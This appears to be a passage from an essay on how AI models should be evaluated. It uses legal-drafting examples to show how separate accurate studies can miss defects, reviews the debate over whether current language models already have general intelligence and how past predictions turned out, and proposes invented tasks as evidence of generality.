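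In one of Reynolds's examples, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it has the relevant texts. In a separate study of a product that searches a legal database and drafts answers to research requests, lawyers who review the drafts catch 99% of the invented citations. A law firm might conclude that the reviewed drafts will be almost free of serious errors.

But the product might miss a controlling case, a precedent that decides the question, on 20% of requests. The remaining citations are all genuine, and the lawyers' instructions don't tell them to look for missing cases. One in five memos would then have a serious defect. Both studies were accurate, but neither would reveal this defect, because the benchmark never tested the search and the review study counted only invented citations.

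Studies can also match on every point and still give the wrong answer together. Reynolds describes a case in which the products with the best benchmark scores make errors that are harder to spot. Here is an illustration with 100 requests for each of two products:

| | Higher benchmark score | Lower benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Defective drafts | 10 | 30 |
| Defects that lawyers catch | 6 | 30 |
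| Defective final memos | 4 | 0 |

One study would correctly find that the product with the higher benchmark score writes fewer defective drafts, and another would correctly find that lawyers catch 36 of the 40 defects, or 90%. From these results, the firm would expect one defective final memo from the higher-scoring product and three from the other. It would actually get four from the higher-scoring product and none from the other, because the first product's defects are mostly omitted cases, which reviewers often miss, while the second's are mostly invented citations, which they always catch.

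The firm could avoid the chain by checking finished memos from its own work. Reynolds works through a hypothetical trial at an Ontario employment-law group, with 200 requests of each of two types. When the question is whether a termination clause is enforceable, 38 drafts have defects, and one memo (0.5%) still does after review. When the question is how much notice a dismissed employee should get, 52 drafts have defects, and 18 memos (9%) still do after review. If the firm tolerates defects in 3% of finished memos, it could use the product for termination clauses but not for notice periods, although both are employment law.

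This trial would justify a decision without showing that the model is good at legal reasoning in general. It also wouldn't show that the benchmark was a useful guide, because the firm tried only one product and couldn't see whether products with higher scores produce better memos.

Tests that cover many subjects can also leave it unclear whether a model is generally capable. High scores in law, mathematics, coding and spatial puzzles could reflect general capability, or only skill at short, self-contained problems in familiar formats. Adding chemistry questions in the same format wouldn't distinguish between these explanations, but a week-long chemistry project might.

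### The case that general intelligence is already here

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue in a comment in *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence by reasonable standards. According to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California, they say a generally intelligent system needn't be perfect, master every subject, think the way people do or surpass human ability, because no individual person does all of this either. They also don't require a body that can move about. Nobody doubted the intelligence of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

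They don't look for a single decisive test. Instead they use a cascade of increasingly demanding evidence:

| Level | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|
| Turing test | Basic literacy and adequate conversation |
| Expert | Olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problems in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs |

They judged that leading models had already met the first two levels. Few people ever meet the third, so it can't be a requirement for general intelligence.

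Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* makes a similar case by comparing today's models with ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by today's standards, but unlike its predecessors, it was programmable for many kinds of calculation. On this view, today's models can be general and still have much room to improve. The comparison is a useful reminder that generality is different from skill. A chess program, for example, can play very well without being general.

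Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, reply that a cascade is only as good as its tests and that its levels don't measure one fixed property. Like Chollet, they add that a score reflects exposure to the material as well as the capacity to learn.

A set of flawed tests may still support a claim about general intelligence. If each test has a different flaw, a narrow system is unlikely to benefit from all of them. The evidence is weaker when the tests share a flaw, as they would if a model had practised extensively for all of them.

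A cascade also suggests that a system at a high level can be trusted with the levels below, which is usually true of people but not always of AI models. Models have proved long-open conjectures while still falling short of an employee's standard on Epoch AI's ordinary office tasks, which most people would have put on a lower level.

*Turing cycles* (2026) points out that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", and much of the dispute depends on which they mean. If general intelligence is flexible competence across many subjects, the evidence for it in current models is strong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines AGI much more strictly, as AI that matches people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. By that definition, current models' failures at routine office work count heavily against the claim that they are AGI.

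### How the predictions turned out

Both sides have made bad predictions. In the 1960s the AI pioneer Herbert Simon expected that within twenty years machines would do any work a person can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Mitchell writes in The Yale Review that ten years later there is a serious shortage of radiologists.

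Sceptics have often underestimated what machines would do next. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked Dreyfus for arguing that a computer-controlled arm couldn't be expected to move fast enough for ping-pong. Robots have since played ping-pong against people. Dreyfus also dismissed the chess programs of the 1960s and then lost a game to one, though he protested that he had never said computers would always play badly.

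Roitblat argued in 2025 that current models couldn't solve "insight problems" unless people had already published the answers. One of these problems is whether 31 dominoes can cover a red and black chessboard with two opposite red corners removed. Trying arrangements could take a very long time, but a short argument shows that it is impossible, because each domino covers one red and one black square, and the board has 30 red squares and 32 black ones. Roitblat thought that models could repeat this kind of argument but not discover a new one. OpenAI's October 2026 proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to prove for 35 years, shows that he was wrong, assuming that the proof required insight.

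Mitchell cited chess and Go as tasks that are hard for people but turned out to be relatively easy for machines. Ngo replied in 2021 that mathematics and physics might then turn out to be easy for machines too, and for mathematics this now looks right.

Some sceptical predictions are hard to test. In 2022 Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence. Developers now also train leading models on images and have them learn practical tasks by trial and error, so if one of these models reached human intelligence, that wouldn't disprove the prediction.

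Sceptics who underestimate what machines will do can still be right about what the machines' success shows. Dreyfus underestimated chess programs, but he was right that good chess wasn't a sign of approaching general intelligence. Failed predictions like his weaken arguments that depend on a fixed list of things machines can't do. They also give sceptics and their opponents reason to be less sure which tasks require general ability.

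### A chess program, a name tagger and a language model

Machines have been better than people at particular tasks for decades. *Pathways to AGI* gives the examples of search engines, which recall more facts than anyone, and spreadsheets, which do complex financial calculations instantly. Nobody considered either a general intelligence. The paper argues that what has changed is the range of contexts in which a single system can perform plausibly.

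The F1 of a program that marks people's names in news articles might rise from 0.90 to 0.93 after its developer adds more labelled sentences to the training data. This is progress for a newspaper that wants to index its archive. But the program can only mark names, so the gain is not evidence of ability in translation or arithmetic. Likewise, a chess program's improvement is not evidence of ability at other tasks, even if its games are impressive.

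If a new version of a language model made the same gain on the same test, the F1 scores alone would be no better evidence of generality. We would need to test whether it also improved at tasks such as translating contracts, finding bugs and planning experiments, and above all at tasks the developer hadn't prepared it for.

A researcher could invent such a task by asking the models, for example, to read a stack of private letters and mark every promise that the writer later broke, after seeing three marked letters as examples. The name tagger couldn't attempt this. If the old language model had an F1 of 0.50 and the new one 0.70, that would be better evidence of growing generality than the rise from 0.90 to 0.93 on names. The evidence would be stronger still if the new model also improved on a dozen other invented tasks that had little in common with the letters. These tests would come closer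 to measuring the ability to acquire new skills, which is what Chollet means by intelligence.
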